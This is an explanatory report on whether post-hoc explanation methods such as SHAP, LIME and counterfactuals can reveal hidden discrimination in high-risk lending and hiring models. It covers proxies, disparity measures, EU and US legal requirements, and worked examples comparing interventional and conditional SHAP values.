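# Whether Post-hoc Explanation Methods Reliably Detect Hidden Unfairness in High-Risk Models

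## What is hidden unfairness, and what does a post-hoc explanation show?

Banks, employers, public agencies and hospitals use statistical models to help decide who gets a loan, a job interview, a benefit or a treatment. Such a model takes facts about a person (its inputs) and returns a score or a decision (its output). Its developers use records of past cases to fit the rule that connects inputs to output, a process called training, rather than writing the rule themselves. A high-risk model is one used in decisions that seriously affect people. In EU law, the term covers systems in the categories listed in the AI Act, the EU's regulation on artificial intelligence.

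Many of these models combine their inputs in ways that nobody can follow by reading them. Researchers have therefore built separate methods that produce a post-hoc explanation, an account of the model's behaviour made after training. *Tensions Between the Proxies of Human Values in AI* (Datta, Nissani and colleagues, 2022) describes why people connect explanations with fairness. An explanation ought to be an intuitive sign of whether a system is fair, and US regulations justify the notices that lenders send to rejected applicants as a way of preventing discrimination. The paper also reports that researchers dispute whether explanations are dependable for this purpose. The dispute is mostly about hidden unfairness, which nobody could find from the list of inputs or the model's overall accuracy.

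### Protected attributes, discrimination and proxies

A protected attribute is a characteristic on which the law forbids discrimination. EU Monitor lists the EU's protected attributes as sex, racial or ethnic origin, religion or belief, disability, age and sexual orientation. In the United States, Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 covers race, colour, religion, sex and national origin in employment, and other federal statutes add disability, genetic information and age (40 and over).

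Direct discrimination is unequal treatment because of a protected attribute. The EU's directive on race, as reproduced in Better Regulation's *Article 2 Concept of discrimination* (2000), defines it as treating one person less favourably than another in a comparable situation on grounds of racial or ethnic origin. Indirect discrimination occurs when an apparently neutral rule puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage without sufficient justification. American lawyers call these disparate treatment and disparate impact.

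The American doctrine of disparate impact comes from *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), which the Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) recounts. Duke Power required a high-school education or a passing score on a general intelligence test. The lower courts had found no intent to discriminate, but the Supreme Court held the requirements unlawful because they fell harder on Black applicants and employees and neither was significantly related to job performance.

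A proxy is an input, or a combination of inputs, that carries information about a protected attribute. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues, 2025) gives the name on a CV as an example of a single input that reveals gender, and a person's browsing history as an example of a combination that does. Deleting the protected attribute from the data, an approach known as fairness through unawareness, does not work because proxies in other columns still carry the information.

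The remaining inputs can still reveal a surprising amount about the protected attribute. Ceccon and colleagues trained a second model to predict the attribute from those inputs, and scored it by the probability that it ranks a random member of one group above a random member of the other. Random guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1. On Adult, a set of US census records often used in fairness research, the score for gender was 0.93. On a set of chest X-rays, where the only input is the image, it was above 0.99. Race was harder to predict from Compas, a dataset on criminal reoffending, with a score of 0.69.

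### Three ways to measure a disparity

A disparity is a measured difference between groups in a model's decisions or errors. The simplest measure compares approval rates. The US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal laws against workplace discrimination, gives an example in *Select Issues* (2023). An algorithm scores a personality test, and 48 of 80 White applicants (60%) advance, compared with 12 of 40 Black applicants (30%). The ratio of the two rates is 30/60, or 50%.

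Whether 50% is low enough to worry about is a matter of convention. The four-fifths rule appears in the EEOC's *Information on impact* (2010), a section of federal guidelines dating from 1978. Under this rule, agencies generally treat a ratio below 80% as evidence of adverse impact. The EEOC called it "merely a rule of thumb" in its 2023 document. A smaller difference can count if it is statistically and practically significant, and a larger one may not if it is based on only a handful of people. For example, if an employer hires three of five men and two of five women, the ratio is 67%, but hiring one more woman would raise it to 100%.

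Its official standing is also in doubt. In June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the US executive branch on the law, concluded that the guidelines are unconstitutional because they allow for liability based on disparate effects alone. According to the law firm Ogletree Deakins, the EEOC's agenda projected a final withdrawal of the guidelines' interpretive parts in November 2026, effective January 2027, while the disparate-impact provisions in Title VII stay in force. The ratio will still be a useful calculation whatever happens to the rule.

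The gap in false negative rates looks at mistakes instead of approvals. A false negative is a person who deserved the favourable outcome, or needed the treatment, and whom the model passed over. If a model misses 10 of every 100 sick men and 25 of every 100 sick women, the gap is 15 percentage points. Ceccon and colleagues compute the same quantity from the other side, as the difference in true positive rates:

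P(approved | group A, deserving) − P(approved | group B, deserving)

The true positive rate and the false negative rate sum to 1, so the two gaps are the same size. The measure's weakness is that identifying the "deserving" requires knowing who really was sick or would have repaid, and the records may be wrong about that.

The last measure is the change in a model's output when an analyst changes only the protected attribute. If a loan applicant scores 0.62 with "male" on the form and 0.55 with "female", the change is 0.07. This measure compares one person with a hypothetical copy of that person, rather than comparing groups, and it comes closest to the idea of direct discrimination. It cannot detect unfairness in a model that does not take sex as an input, because the change is then always zero.

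Different measures can give different results for the same model. Suppose that 50 of 100 applicants in group A and 25 of 100 in group B would repay a loan, and that a model that doesn't take the protected attribute as an input approves exactly those 75 people. It makes no errors, so the gap in false negative rates is zero. Changing an applicant's protected attribute doesn't change the decision. Yet group B's approval rate is 50% of group A's, far below four-fifths. Datta and colleagues count more than 21 technical definitions of fairness in the literature, and note that the main families of definitions generally cannot all hold at once. A claim that an explanation "detects unfairness" is therefore incomplete without the measure used.

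### Where unfairness can hide

The simplest case is direct use, where the protected attribute is an input and changes the score. This is hidden only from people who can neither see the list of inputs nor query the model, since anyone who can query it can change the attribute and see whether the score changes.

A single proxy is harder to recognise. In a segregated city, postcode may track ethnicity closely, so a model that marks down certain postcodes will also mark down certain ethnic groups, even though changing an applicant's recorded ethnicity has no effect on the result. To recognise the problem, an auditor needs to know who lives where, and that information is not in the model. Many proxies also carry information that a lender may legitimately want. Years of unbroken employment may predict repayment but also track sex, because women more often interrupt their careers to care for children.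 Nothing in the model separates the feature's use as a predictor of repayment from its role as a proxy for sex.

Two inputs can together reveal a person's group even when neither is a proxy by itself. For example, two towns of equal size might each be split in half by a river. In one town, the minority lives north of the river and everyone else lives south of it. In the other, the sides are reversed. A resident's group can be identified exactly from the town and the side of the river together, but not from either alone. A model could use this pair to lower the score of every minority resident. An analyst who varied one input at a time and averaged over everyone would see no effect from either. Effects that depend on the values of two or more inputs together are called interactions.

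Finally, unfairness can be hidden in the training target, the recorded outcome that a model learns to predict. Arrest records are used as a proxy for crime, but police make more arrests in the neighbourhoods they patrol more. Similarly, doctors underdiagnose patients with poor access to care, so recorded diagnoses are a biased proxy for illness. A model can predict such a target accurately from sensible-looking inputs and still reproduce the unfairness in the records. The gap in false negative rates may not reveal it either, if the auditor takes the "true" outcomes from the same records.

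Ceccon and colleagues measured how much a biased target increases unfairness. They took existing datasets, switched a share of the favourable outcomes in the disadvantaged group to unfavourable, trained models on the altered records and tested them on unaltered ones. On the Adult dataset, switching 20% of these outcomes for women raised the gap in true positive rates from 8 to 21 percentage points, and switching all of them raised it to 55. Removing the disadvantaged group from the training data entirely had a much smaller effect, and in six of eight comparisons the gap did not grow significantly.

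The damage also depended on how strong the proxies were. On Compas and another dataset with weak proxies, the gap did not change significantly even when the researchers switched every favourable outcome. A model can only reproduce a bias against a group if its inputs let it distinguish that group from others. A biased target therefore does most harm when combined with strong proxies. The "unaltered" records in these experiments are the original data, which may already have been biased.

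### What the explanations return

A lender's model might give the average applicant a 60% chance of repaying and one particular applicant 42%. The main kinds of explanation each give different information about that model.

A feature attribution gives each input a number for its contribution to an output. SHAP is a family of feature attributions based on the Shapley value, a formula from cooperative game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its members. Here it might divide the 18-point gap between the applicant and the average into −12 for income, −9 for existing debt and +3 for time in the job. Analysts often average the absolute values of these numbers over many applicants to rank the inputs for the model as a whole.

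LIME generates many slightly altered copies of the applicant's data, collects the model's output for each, and fits a simple formula to the results, counting the most similar copies most heavily. The formula is a surrogate, a simple model fitted to imitate a complex one, and its weights are the explanation. They might show, for example, that every extra £1,000 of debt lowers the score by two points. The weights hold only for cases close to this applicant. Other surrogates imitate the model for all cases at once.

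A partial dependence plot is a curve showing how a model's average score changes with one input, such as income. It does not explain any individual applicant's score. To make the plot, the analyst sets that input to the same value for everybody in the dataset, averages the model's outputs, and repeats this for the next value.

A counterfactual explanation shows the applicant a change that would have reversed the decision. For example, the lender would have approved the loan if the applicant's debt had been £3,000 lower. There are usually many such changes, and the method or its user picks one.

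Saliency maps are mostly used for images. They colour each part of a picture by how strongly a small change there would alter the model's output. For example, a doctor might see a bright patch over one lung in an X-ray.

None of these outputs compares groups. To draw a conclusion about fairness from any of them, someone has to look for the protected attribute or a suspected proxy among the inputs, or produce separate explanations for men and women and compare them. Fidelity, meaning how closely an explanation or surrogate matches what the model does, also matters. Datta and colleagues regard both LIME and SHAP as local approximations, and report some critics' argument that an explanation could be completely faithful to a model only if it were equal to the model.

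Because of that argument, some researchers reject complex models for serious decisions. They prefer models that are interpretable by design, meaning simple enough that the model's own structure serves as the explanation. A credit scorecard, the usual example, might add 20 points for an income above some level, subtract 15 for a missed payment, and approve applicants who reach 50. Because the scorecard is both the model and the explanation, there is no gap in fidelity between them. Datta and colleagues favour such models and note that researchers question whether they are really less accurate, but concede that too many inputs, or overly engineered ones, can make them hard to read as well. A readable rule can also leave out relevant information, such as who lives in a postcode that loses an applicant 10 points.

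### Detecting, tracing and justifying

People who discuss fair models often fail to distinguish three tasks: detecting a disparity, finding its cause, and judging whether it is justified. Detecting a disparity requires the decisions and each person's group, plus the true outcomes if the measure concerns errors. It does not require knowing how the model works internally. In the EEOC's personality-test example, four counts were enough to detect the disparity. A comparison of decisions or errors alone across groups is called an outcome test.

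Finding the cause means identifying the input, combination of inputs or training target that produces the disparity. Courts treat this as a separate step. According to the Office of Legal Counsel, the Supreme Court in *Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Atonio* (1989) refused to accept raw statistics about a cannery's workforce and required the plaintiffs to isolate the specific practice responsible. Explanations look most promising for finding the cause, since they at least provide some information about inputs.

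Whether a disparity is justified is a legal and moral judgement that no attribution or curve can settle, and reasonable people apply different standards. The EEOC wrote in 2023 that an employer can defend a selection procedure by showing that it is necessary to the safe and efficient performance of the job, though a less discriminatory alternative may still exist. The Office of Legal Counsel's standard, issued three years later, would require only that the practice rationally serve a valid business purpose. A personality test with a ratio of 50% might fail the EEOC's standard and pass the other with the same applicant scores.

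A method reliably detects unfairness if it produces few misses and few false alarms. Suppose an auditor examines 100 models, 20 of which are unfair by some agreed measure, and a method flags 15 of those 20 and 8 of the other 80. Its miss rate is 25% and its false-alarm rate is 10%. Both rates are needed to judge a method, because one that flagged all 100 models would have no misses but would not help the auditor tell unfair models from fair ones.

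Misses and false alarms are harder to count for explanations, because an explanation is a set of numbers, a curve or a picture, and someone has to decide what counts as a flag. For example, one could flag any model in which sex ranks among the five most important inputs. This rule would miss every model that disadvantages women through proxies alone, and it would raise a false alarm over a medical model that uses sex to diagnose men and women equally well.

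## What does the law ask explanations to prove?

No general rule in EU or US law requires a lender or employer to use an explanation to prove that its model is fair. In the laws that mention them, explanations serve narrower purposes, such as helping a bank's staff interpret a score or telling applicants why they were rejected. Separate laws prohibit discrimination, and people who allege indirect discrimination usually rely on group statistics. Both kinds of law changed in 2026, when the EU postponed most of its duties on high-risk models and the US agency that regulates consumer lending dropped the test that held lenders responsible for the effects of a neutral policy.

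### Duties on companies under the AI Act

The AI Act divides its duties between providers, who develop a system or put it on the market, and deployers, who use it. A software firm that sells a credit-scoring model is a provider, and the bank that buys it is a deployer.

The main duty to look for bias falls on providers and concerns their data. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 10*, the European Commission's current version of the text, requires them to examine their training, validation and testing data for biases likely to lead to unlawful discrimination. They must also take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and mitigate those biases. Providers also have to state their assumptions about what the data measure, so a developer who uses arrests as a measure of crime would at least have to state that assumption.

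Article 10 doesn't mention explanations or specify a measure of disparity or a threshold. A conscientious provider would probably run the finished model on the test data and compare results across groups, but the article doesn't prescribe a method.

The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 13* treats explanations as part of the duty to inform deployers. It requires a high-risk system to be transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The provider's instructions must describe, "where applicable", the system's technical ability to supply information that helps explain its output. They must also describe, "when appropriate", its performance for specific groups of people. A provider could meet the first requirement with SHAP values and still have to meet the second, since nothing in the article lets one replace the other. The two qualifying phrases leave plenty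 of room for argument about when each requirement applies.

Article 14, on human oversight, requires that the people who supervise a high-risk system be able to interpret its output correctly, using whatever interpretation tools are available, and to disregard or reverse it. Its stated aim is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including the right not to suffer discrimination. A bank might respond by showing its loan officers a chart of feature attributions next to each score. An officer could notice a strange reason in a particular case, but the chart would not show approval rates for men and women.

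None of these three articles binds anyone yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published in the Official Journal of the European Union and known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the AI Act and has been in force since 27 July 2026. It delayed the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. These systems are covered by Annex III, the Act's list of sensitive uses, which includes hiring, credit scoring and eligibility for public benefits. High-risk systems within regulated products, such as many medical devices, have until 2 August 2028, as FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) shows. The legislators' reason for the delay was that technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

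Many existing models may remain exempt for longer. Under the amended Article 111, the Act applies to operators of high-risk systems already in use before those dates only if the systems' design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A private lender has no such deadline for an existing scoring model if its design does not change significantly.

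### Permission to use sensitive data

To compare groups, a company has to know who belongs to each one. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts the use of "special categories" of personal data, including ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation. A company that wanted to test its model for ethnic bias could therefore be unsure whether it was allowed to hold the data it needed.

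The Omnibus addressed this with a new Article 4a, which lets providers of high-risk systems exceptionally process special categories of data to the extent strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. The earlier Article 10(5) gave only those providers this permission. Article 4a also gives it to deployers of high-risk systems and to providers and deployers of other AI systems, but doesn't require these added groups to look for bias.

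To use special-category data, the company must show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. It must secure the special-category data, limit who can see them and keep them from other parties, which could complicate an outside auditor's work. It must delete them once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first, and record why it needed them. Sex and age are not special categories under the GDPR, so a test for sex or age bias needs only an ordinary legal basis.

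Article 4a has been available since summer 2026, well before the duty to examine data begins. According to the regulation's preamble in the Official Journal of the European Union, this lets providers lawfully start looking for bias while they prepare. The preamble also calls bias detection a substantial public interest. The legislators accepted that some biases cannot be found without knowing people's actual group membership, since they allowed sensitive data only where nothing else will work.

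### When does the right to an explanation apply?

Article 86 of the AI Act gives affected people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the decision-making procedure and of the main elements of the decision (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 86*). The right applies when the deployer based the decision on the output of a system listed in Annex III, the decision has legal or similarly significant effects, and the person considers that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. Systems for critical infrastructure are exempt. The right also doesn't cover a diagnostic model that counts as high-risk only because it is a medical device, since medical devices come under a different annex.

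The start date depends on Article 113, reproduced as amended in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*. The Act applies from 2 August 2026, except for parts that have their own date. The Omnibus set new dates for the first three sections of Chapter III, which contain Articles 10, 13 and 14. Article 86 is in Chapter IX and has no separate date, so by the letter of the Act it has applied since 2 August 2026. The *Article 86* page on artificialintelligenceact.eu gives the same date, while the site's *Article 13* page gives December 2027 for Annex III systems. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a guide by the law firm A&O Shearman, also gives 2 August as the general start date for provisions that the Omnibus did not postpone.

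It is less clear whether anybody can use the right yet. Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify a system as high-risk are in the postponed part of the Act. The exemption for existing systems, read literally, also removes the whole Act, including Article 86, from any private system in service before December 2027 unless its design changes significantly afterwards. A bank could argue on either ground that it owes no explanation under Article 86 today. A rejected applicant could reply that Annex III already lists credit scoring, and that legislators who went through the Act article by article would have postponed Article 86 if they had wanted to. The bank's argument from the exemption seems harder to answer, because it rests on the wording of a provision that the legislators had just revised.

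Article 86 also applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right. BEUC's *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper from the European federation of consumer organisations, interprets this to mean that Article 86 doesn't apply where the GDPR already entitles someone to an explanation. A commentary published by AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme on algorithms and public values, argues that Article 86 may therefore have limited practical effect.

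### The GDPR and *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*

The older right, in Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR, lets a person subject to an automated decision ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved", along with the decision's significance and expected consequences. It mainly covers decisions a machine makes alone. Article 86 of the AI Act also covers decisions an official makes based on a model's output. The EU Court of Justice narrowed that gap in its 2023 *SCHUFA* ruling, which treated a credit score as an automated decision in itself if the lender relies heavily on it.

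Lawyers argued for years over whether Article 15 requires an explanation of the particular decision or only a general description of the system. The Court answered in February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22). A mobile phone operator had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract after an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria found her credit insufficient. When she asked how the company had reached that result, it refused to tell her, citing trade secrets among other grounds. According to BEUC, the Court recognised a genuine right to an explanation and required the company to explain the procedure and principles it had actually used to obtain her result.

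The Court also said it could be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result, which is close to what a counterfactual explanation provides. A complex formula would not be enough, because she could not be expected to understand it. A company that claims trade secrecy must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which then weighs the company's interests against those of the person seeking the explanation.

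The explanation was meant to let her exercise her other rights under the GDPR, such as expressing her point of view and contesting the decision. She asked about her own data, and the ruling entitles her to an answer about that data. Dun & Bradstreet could therefore comply fully without saying anything about how its scores differ between, for instance, Austrian-born and foreign-born customers.

### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

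American lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit since the 1970s. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires a lender to give a rejected applicant either the specific, principal reasons for the refusal or notice of the right to ask for them. The lender can't just cite internal policy or say that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score.

The official commentary on the regulation advises that listing more than four reasons in this statement is unlikely to help. The lender needn't say how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so "length of residence" is enough. To select the reasons, the commentary suggests finding the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average of either all applicants or those who only just passed. This is much like a feature attribution, and SHAP fits easily into the procedure because it also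 compares a person with an average.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which enforces these rules for many lenders, issued two circulars on complex algorithms. In the 2022 circular, it concluded that lenders may not use a model so complex that they cannot identify the specific reasons for a refusal. It also warned that post-hoc explanations only approximate a model, and that lenders who rely on them must be able to validate the approximation, which may be impossible for the least interpretable models. In the 2023 circular, it told lenders not to pick the closest reason on its sample form if that wasn't the real one. The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025. Regulation B still requires specific reasons, but lenders no longer have the agency's official view on whether a SHAP ranking can supply them.

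Until 2026, Regulation B also covered lending practices' effects on groups, and its commentary described an "effects test" modelled on *Griggs*, the 1971 employment case. In the commentary's example, a minimum income for an overdraft facility might lead a lender to reject women and minority applicants more often, but the lender could probably keep the requirement if income had a demonstrable relationship to creditworthiness. A CFPB rule of 22 April 2026, effective from 21 July, removed the test. Intentional discrimination in lending remains unlawful under the Act. For mortgages, the Fair Housing Act provides a separate route, because the Supreme Court held in 2015 that it allows disparate-impact claims.

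Federal credit rules therefore still require a lender to tell each rejected applicant which factors counted, but Regulation B no longer includes a test of whether those factors exclude one group more than another.

Some states still ask whether lending models have a disparate impact. In July 2025 the Massachusetts attorney general announced a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest, a student-loan company, over its automated underwriting. One of Earnest's models used the average loan default rate at an applicant's college. The attorney general alleged that this disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants and that Earnest had failed to test its models for disparate impact. Earnest had also automatically rejected some applicants because of their immigration status.

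Since January 2026, Illinois has barred employers from using AI that has a discriminatory effect and from using zip codes as proxies for protected attributes. Colorado's AI act, as first passed in 2024, required deployers both to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, including unlawful differences in impact, and to give people the principal reasons for an adverse decision. In 2025, before any of these duties took effect, legislators delayed the act's start.

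### Reasons for one person and comparisons between groups

A lender can give someone reasons for a decision using the model and that person's data, but showing indirect discrimination requires data on everyone to whom the lender applies the model.

Suppose a lender operating in two towns approves only applicants who have spent at least two years in their current job. In the first town, 20% of both male and female applicants have spent less time than that in their jobs, so the lender approves 80% of each group. In the second, 20% of men and 44% of women have, so it approves 80% of men and 56% of women. Women's approval rate there is 70% of men's, which is below the four-fifths threshold.

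Every rejected applicant in both towns receives the same letter, which gives "length of employment" as the reason. The letters are all accurate, and the explanation has perfect fidelity because the rule is simple. Nobody could tell from the letters which town has the disparity. An investigator who collected them all, recorded each recipient's sex and knew the number of applicants could identify the town by counting, without using the stated reasons. Those reasons would help afterwards, in tracing the disparity to the employment rule.

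Courts have long accepted that group statistics can make up for a lack of reasons for individual decisions. In *Danfoss* (1989), the EU Court of Justice considered a pay system so opaque that employees could not tell how their pay was set. It held that if a woman showed that women's average pay was lower than men's across a relatively large number of employees, the employer had to prove that the system did not discriminate.

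Vale, El-Sharif and Ali (2022), in *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) post-hoc explainability methods*, examined whether post-hoc explanations could satisfy the definitions of discrimination in EU law. They concluded that these explanations could not guarantee a model's fairness, partly because the methods only approximate the model they explain. They accept that explanations are often useful, but object to relying on them as the only safeguard in serious decisions. They also criticise EU non-discrimination law as poorly suited to algorithmic decisions.

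This conclusion matters most for companies that offer an explanation as a defence. A bank might produce attributions in which ethnicity contributes nothing to any score. If the attributions are faithful, they are good evidence that the model doesn't use ethnicity directly, but no evidence about whether it uses proxies such as postcode. The example of the two towns suggests that better explanation methods would not solve this problem, because even a perfect explanation of every refusal is compatible with both equal and unequal approval rates.

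The case for explanations is stronger from the claimant's side. BEUC argues that people need to know which factors influenced a decision before they can recognise a mistake or discrimination and decide whether to complain. It wants the two rights linked, so that a person first asks for an explanation under Article 86 and then, if the answer suggests a breach, complains to the national authority under Article 85. BEUC also wants deployers to explain significant decisions without being asked, and to give reasons promptly when they refuse.

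A refusal to explain can have some value as evidence. In *Meister* (2012), a German company had twice rejected a job applicant without an interview, and she wanted to know whom it had hired and why. The EU Court of Justice held that she had no right to that information, but that a national court could consider the company's silence when deciding whether there was a presumption of discrimination.

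BEUC goes too far in suggesting that an individual explanation could reveal that a system used biased data or had not been properly validated. A person who learns that a short employment history cost them a loan cannot tell from that whether the training records were biased against women. But they could correct the dates if the bank had them wrong, or ask a consumer organisation to look into the rule. A&O Shearman notes that an article that took effect on 27 July 2026 lets such organisations bring collective actions under the AI Act.

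In the Earnest case, an accurate letter that gave immigration status as the reason would have exposed that rule to the first applicant who received one. But an accurate letter that gave the college's default rate would have told a Black graduate only that other students from the same college had failed to repay. Only a comparison between groups could show that this input lowered approval rates for Black and Hispanic applicants overall.

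## Can feature attributions expose discrimination through proxies?

A SHAP chart can show that a lender's model marks down applicants from certain postcodes. It may or may not also indicate that the model disadvantages the ethnic group living there, depending on how the analyst handles the features left out when computing each value. For the same model, one version of SHAP can give group membership a value of exactly zero while another gives it a negative value. Neither value measures the difference in approval rates. When inputs are strongly correlated, retraining alone can also move a proxy up or down the importance ranking.

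### How SHAP divides up a score

Suppose n players form a team, and v(S) is what a subset S of them would earn without the others. When player i joins S, earnings rise by v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S). This amount depends on who has already joined, so the Shapley value averages it over every order in which the team could assemble:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every subset S that does not contain i. The fraction is the share of all orderings in which exactly the members of S come before i.

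*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) lists the axioms that make the Shapley value the only possible way to divide a game's winnings among its players. Players who always add the same amount get equal shares, a player who never adds anything gets nothing, and a player's shares in two separate games add up to that player's share in the combined game.

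SHAP treats the model's inputs as players in a game and one person's score as the winnings. When no inputs are known, v is the average score over everybody. When all of them are known, v is the person's own score, so the attributions add up to the difference between the two. Defining v is harder when only some inputs are known, because the model can't score an incomplete application. The analyst has to fill in the missing inputs with values from other people's records and average the resulting scores.

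The interventional version draws the missing inputs from the whole dataset, regardless of what the analyst already knows about the person. The conditional version draws them only from people who match the person on the known inputs. If f is the model, x the person's values and X those of a randomly chosen person, then:

Interventional: v(S) = average of f(x for inputs in S, X for the rest)

Conditional: v(S) = average of f(X) among people whose inputs in S equal x

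For example, if the analyst knows only an applicant's postcode, the interventional version fills in incomes from applicants everywhere, while the conditional version uses incomes from that postcode. The two versions agree when inputs are independent, but a proxy is by definition correlated with a protected attribute, so they often disagree in fairness work. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a survey of these methods, recommends interventional values for debugging a model and conditional values for measuring how well an input predicts the output in real data. It also recommends that researchers state which version they computed.

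An auditor can't tell from the name SHAP whether a tool computes conditional or interventional values. Lundberg and Lee, who introduced SHAP in 2017, defined it with conditional averages. But Kumar and colleagues point out that KernelSHAP, Lundberg and Lee's algorithm for any type of model, fills in missing inputs as if they were independent, so it actually computes interventional values. TreeSHAP, a faster algorithm for models built from decision trees, has a conditional mode, but that mode always gives zero to a variable the trees don't use. An auditor who adds a column for ethnicity that the model doesn't use will therefore get zero for it from either algorithm.

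### Why an unused input gets zero

The interventional version gives input i an attribution of zero if changing i alone never changes the model's score. To prove this, take any set S of known inputs that doesn't include i. To compute v(S), the analyst draws i and all the other missing inputs from the whole dataset. To compute v(S ∪ {i}), the analyst fixes i at the person's own value and draws the others as before. The two calculations differ only in the value of i, which doesn't affect the score, so v(S ∪ {i}) = v(S). Every term in the Shapley formula is therefore zero, and so is φᵢ.

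This holds however complex the model is, and however strongly i is associated with the inputs the model does use. The proof fails for the conditional version because fixing i changes which people the analyst draws from. If people in group B mostly live in one postcode, fixing group membership at B also changes the mix of postcodes.

### A lender that uses postcode

Consider a lender whose applicants come in equal numbers from groups A and B. Postcode Z is 1 for 80% of group B and 20% of group A. Income I is 1 (high) for half of each group, independently of postcode. The model computes

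score = 0.5 + 0.3I − 0.2Z

and the lender approves everyone who scores 0.5 or above. The only applicants who fall short are those with a low income and Z = 1, who score 0.3. They make up 10% of group A and 40% of group B, so the lender approves 90% of A and 60% of B. The ratio is 67%, well below four-fifths.

For a weighted sum like this model, an input's interventional value is its weight times the difference between the person's value and the average. Half of all applicants have Z = 1, so living there has a value of −0.2 × (1 − 0.5) = −0.10. Low income has a value of −0.15, and group membership gets 0 because it isn't in the formula. Adding these values to the average score of 0.55 gives a rejected applicant's score of 0.30.

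To compute conditional values, the auditor adds group membership to the list of inputs even though the model doesn't use it. Suppose an applicant belongs to group B and has Z = 1. The postcode term averages −0.10 over all applicants, −0.16 over group B, and −0.20 over people with Z = 1. If group comes first, it changes the average from −0.10 to −0.16, a contribution of −0.06, and postcode contributes the remaining −0.04. If postcode comes first, it contributes −0.10 and group contributes nothing. Averaged over both orders, the contributions are −0.03 for group and −0.07 for postcode.

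| Low-income member of B with Z = 1 | Interventional | Conditional, with group added |
|---|---|---|
| Income | −0.15 | −0.15 |
| Postcode | −0.10 | −0.07 |
| Group membership | 0 | −0.03 |
| Total | −0.25 | −0.25 |

An auditor could correctly conclude from the interventional values that the model doesn't use group membership, but not that it is fair. The chart does show postcode as the second-largest factor, so an auditor who knew that most residents there belong to B could investigate further.

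The auditor would learn from the conditional values that members of B tend to get lower scores than average, which is a good reason to look for a proxy. But the auditor might also wrongly accuse the lender of direct discrimination, even though changing this applicant's recorded group from B to A would leave the score at 0.3.

The conditional version gives this hint only because the auditor supplied everyone's group. Income and postcode are independent in this example, so running the conditional version on those two inputs alone would give the same −0.15 and −0.10 as the interventional version.

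The auditor can't determine the size of the disparity in approvals from either set of values, because both explain the score, and approval also depends on the lender's cut-off. Changing the cut-off can change the disparity without changing any attribution in the table. With a cut-off of 0.55, the lender would approve exactly the high-income applicants, who are half of each group, and the disparity would disappear. With a cut-off of 0.7, it would approve 40% of A and 10% of B.

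*FairLint-DL* (2026), which presents a tool for finding bias in neural networks, reports a similar pattern in real data. On the Adult census records, race had a SHAP importance of only 0.010, but the network gave one racial group the favourable prediction at 56% of another group's rate. The paper suggests that correlated inputs act as proxies for race. This is plausible, but the two numbers alone don't prove it, because an importance averaged over everyone can also be small when the effect falls on a small group. The tool trained the network itself, so the result is weak evidence about any lender's or employer's model.

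### Should an input the model ignores get a value?

Kumar and colleagues call this the "indirect influence" debate. Some researchers think an explanation should reflect the information a model has, including information it gets through other inputs. Their standard example is redlining, the practice of refusing loans in neighbourhoods where many Black people lived. Others find it paradoxical to say that an input influenced a model that never used it.

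Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, defend the interventional version on causal grounds. They distinguish a person's real characteristics from the values entered into the model. Only the entered values cause the output, and an analyst can change one of them without changing the others. To measure an input's contribution, the analyst should therefore imagine making that change, as the interventional version does.

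In their example, a model returns its first input, which is 0 or 1, and ignores its second, which always has the same value as the first. The conditional version gives the second input a value of +0.25 or −0.25, half the total, and the interventional version gives it zero. They consider a non-zero value for an irrelevant input plainly an error, and they warn against trying to "improve" SHAP by estimating conditional averages more accurately.

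Janzing and colleagues also ran simulations with simple weighted-sum models, in which the interventional values came closer to the correct answers. But they defined the correct answer as each feature's weight times the difference between its value and its average, which is the interventional value itself. The simulations therefore show how much the two versions can differ, but not which one an auditor should use.

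The case for conditional values is that two models can make the same decisions while using different inputs. Frye, de Mijolla et al. (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, imagine that a person's sex can be worked out exactly from their other details. A developer could then replace sex in the model with a calculation from those details. Everyone would get the same score, and any bias would remain, but the interventional value for sex would drop to zero. The conditional value would not change, because it depends only on how the model scores realistic applicants.

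They tested this on the Adult census records, where the other inputs reveal sex unusually well. They trained a neural network to predict whether people earned more than $50,000, then trained it further with a penalty for depending on sex. The retrained network made the same predictions as the original on 98.5% of the data. Its interventional value for sex was zero, but the two networks had similar conditional values for sex. An auditor who looked only at the interventional value for sex would have thought the penalty had worked.

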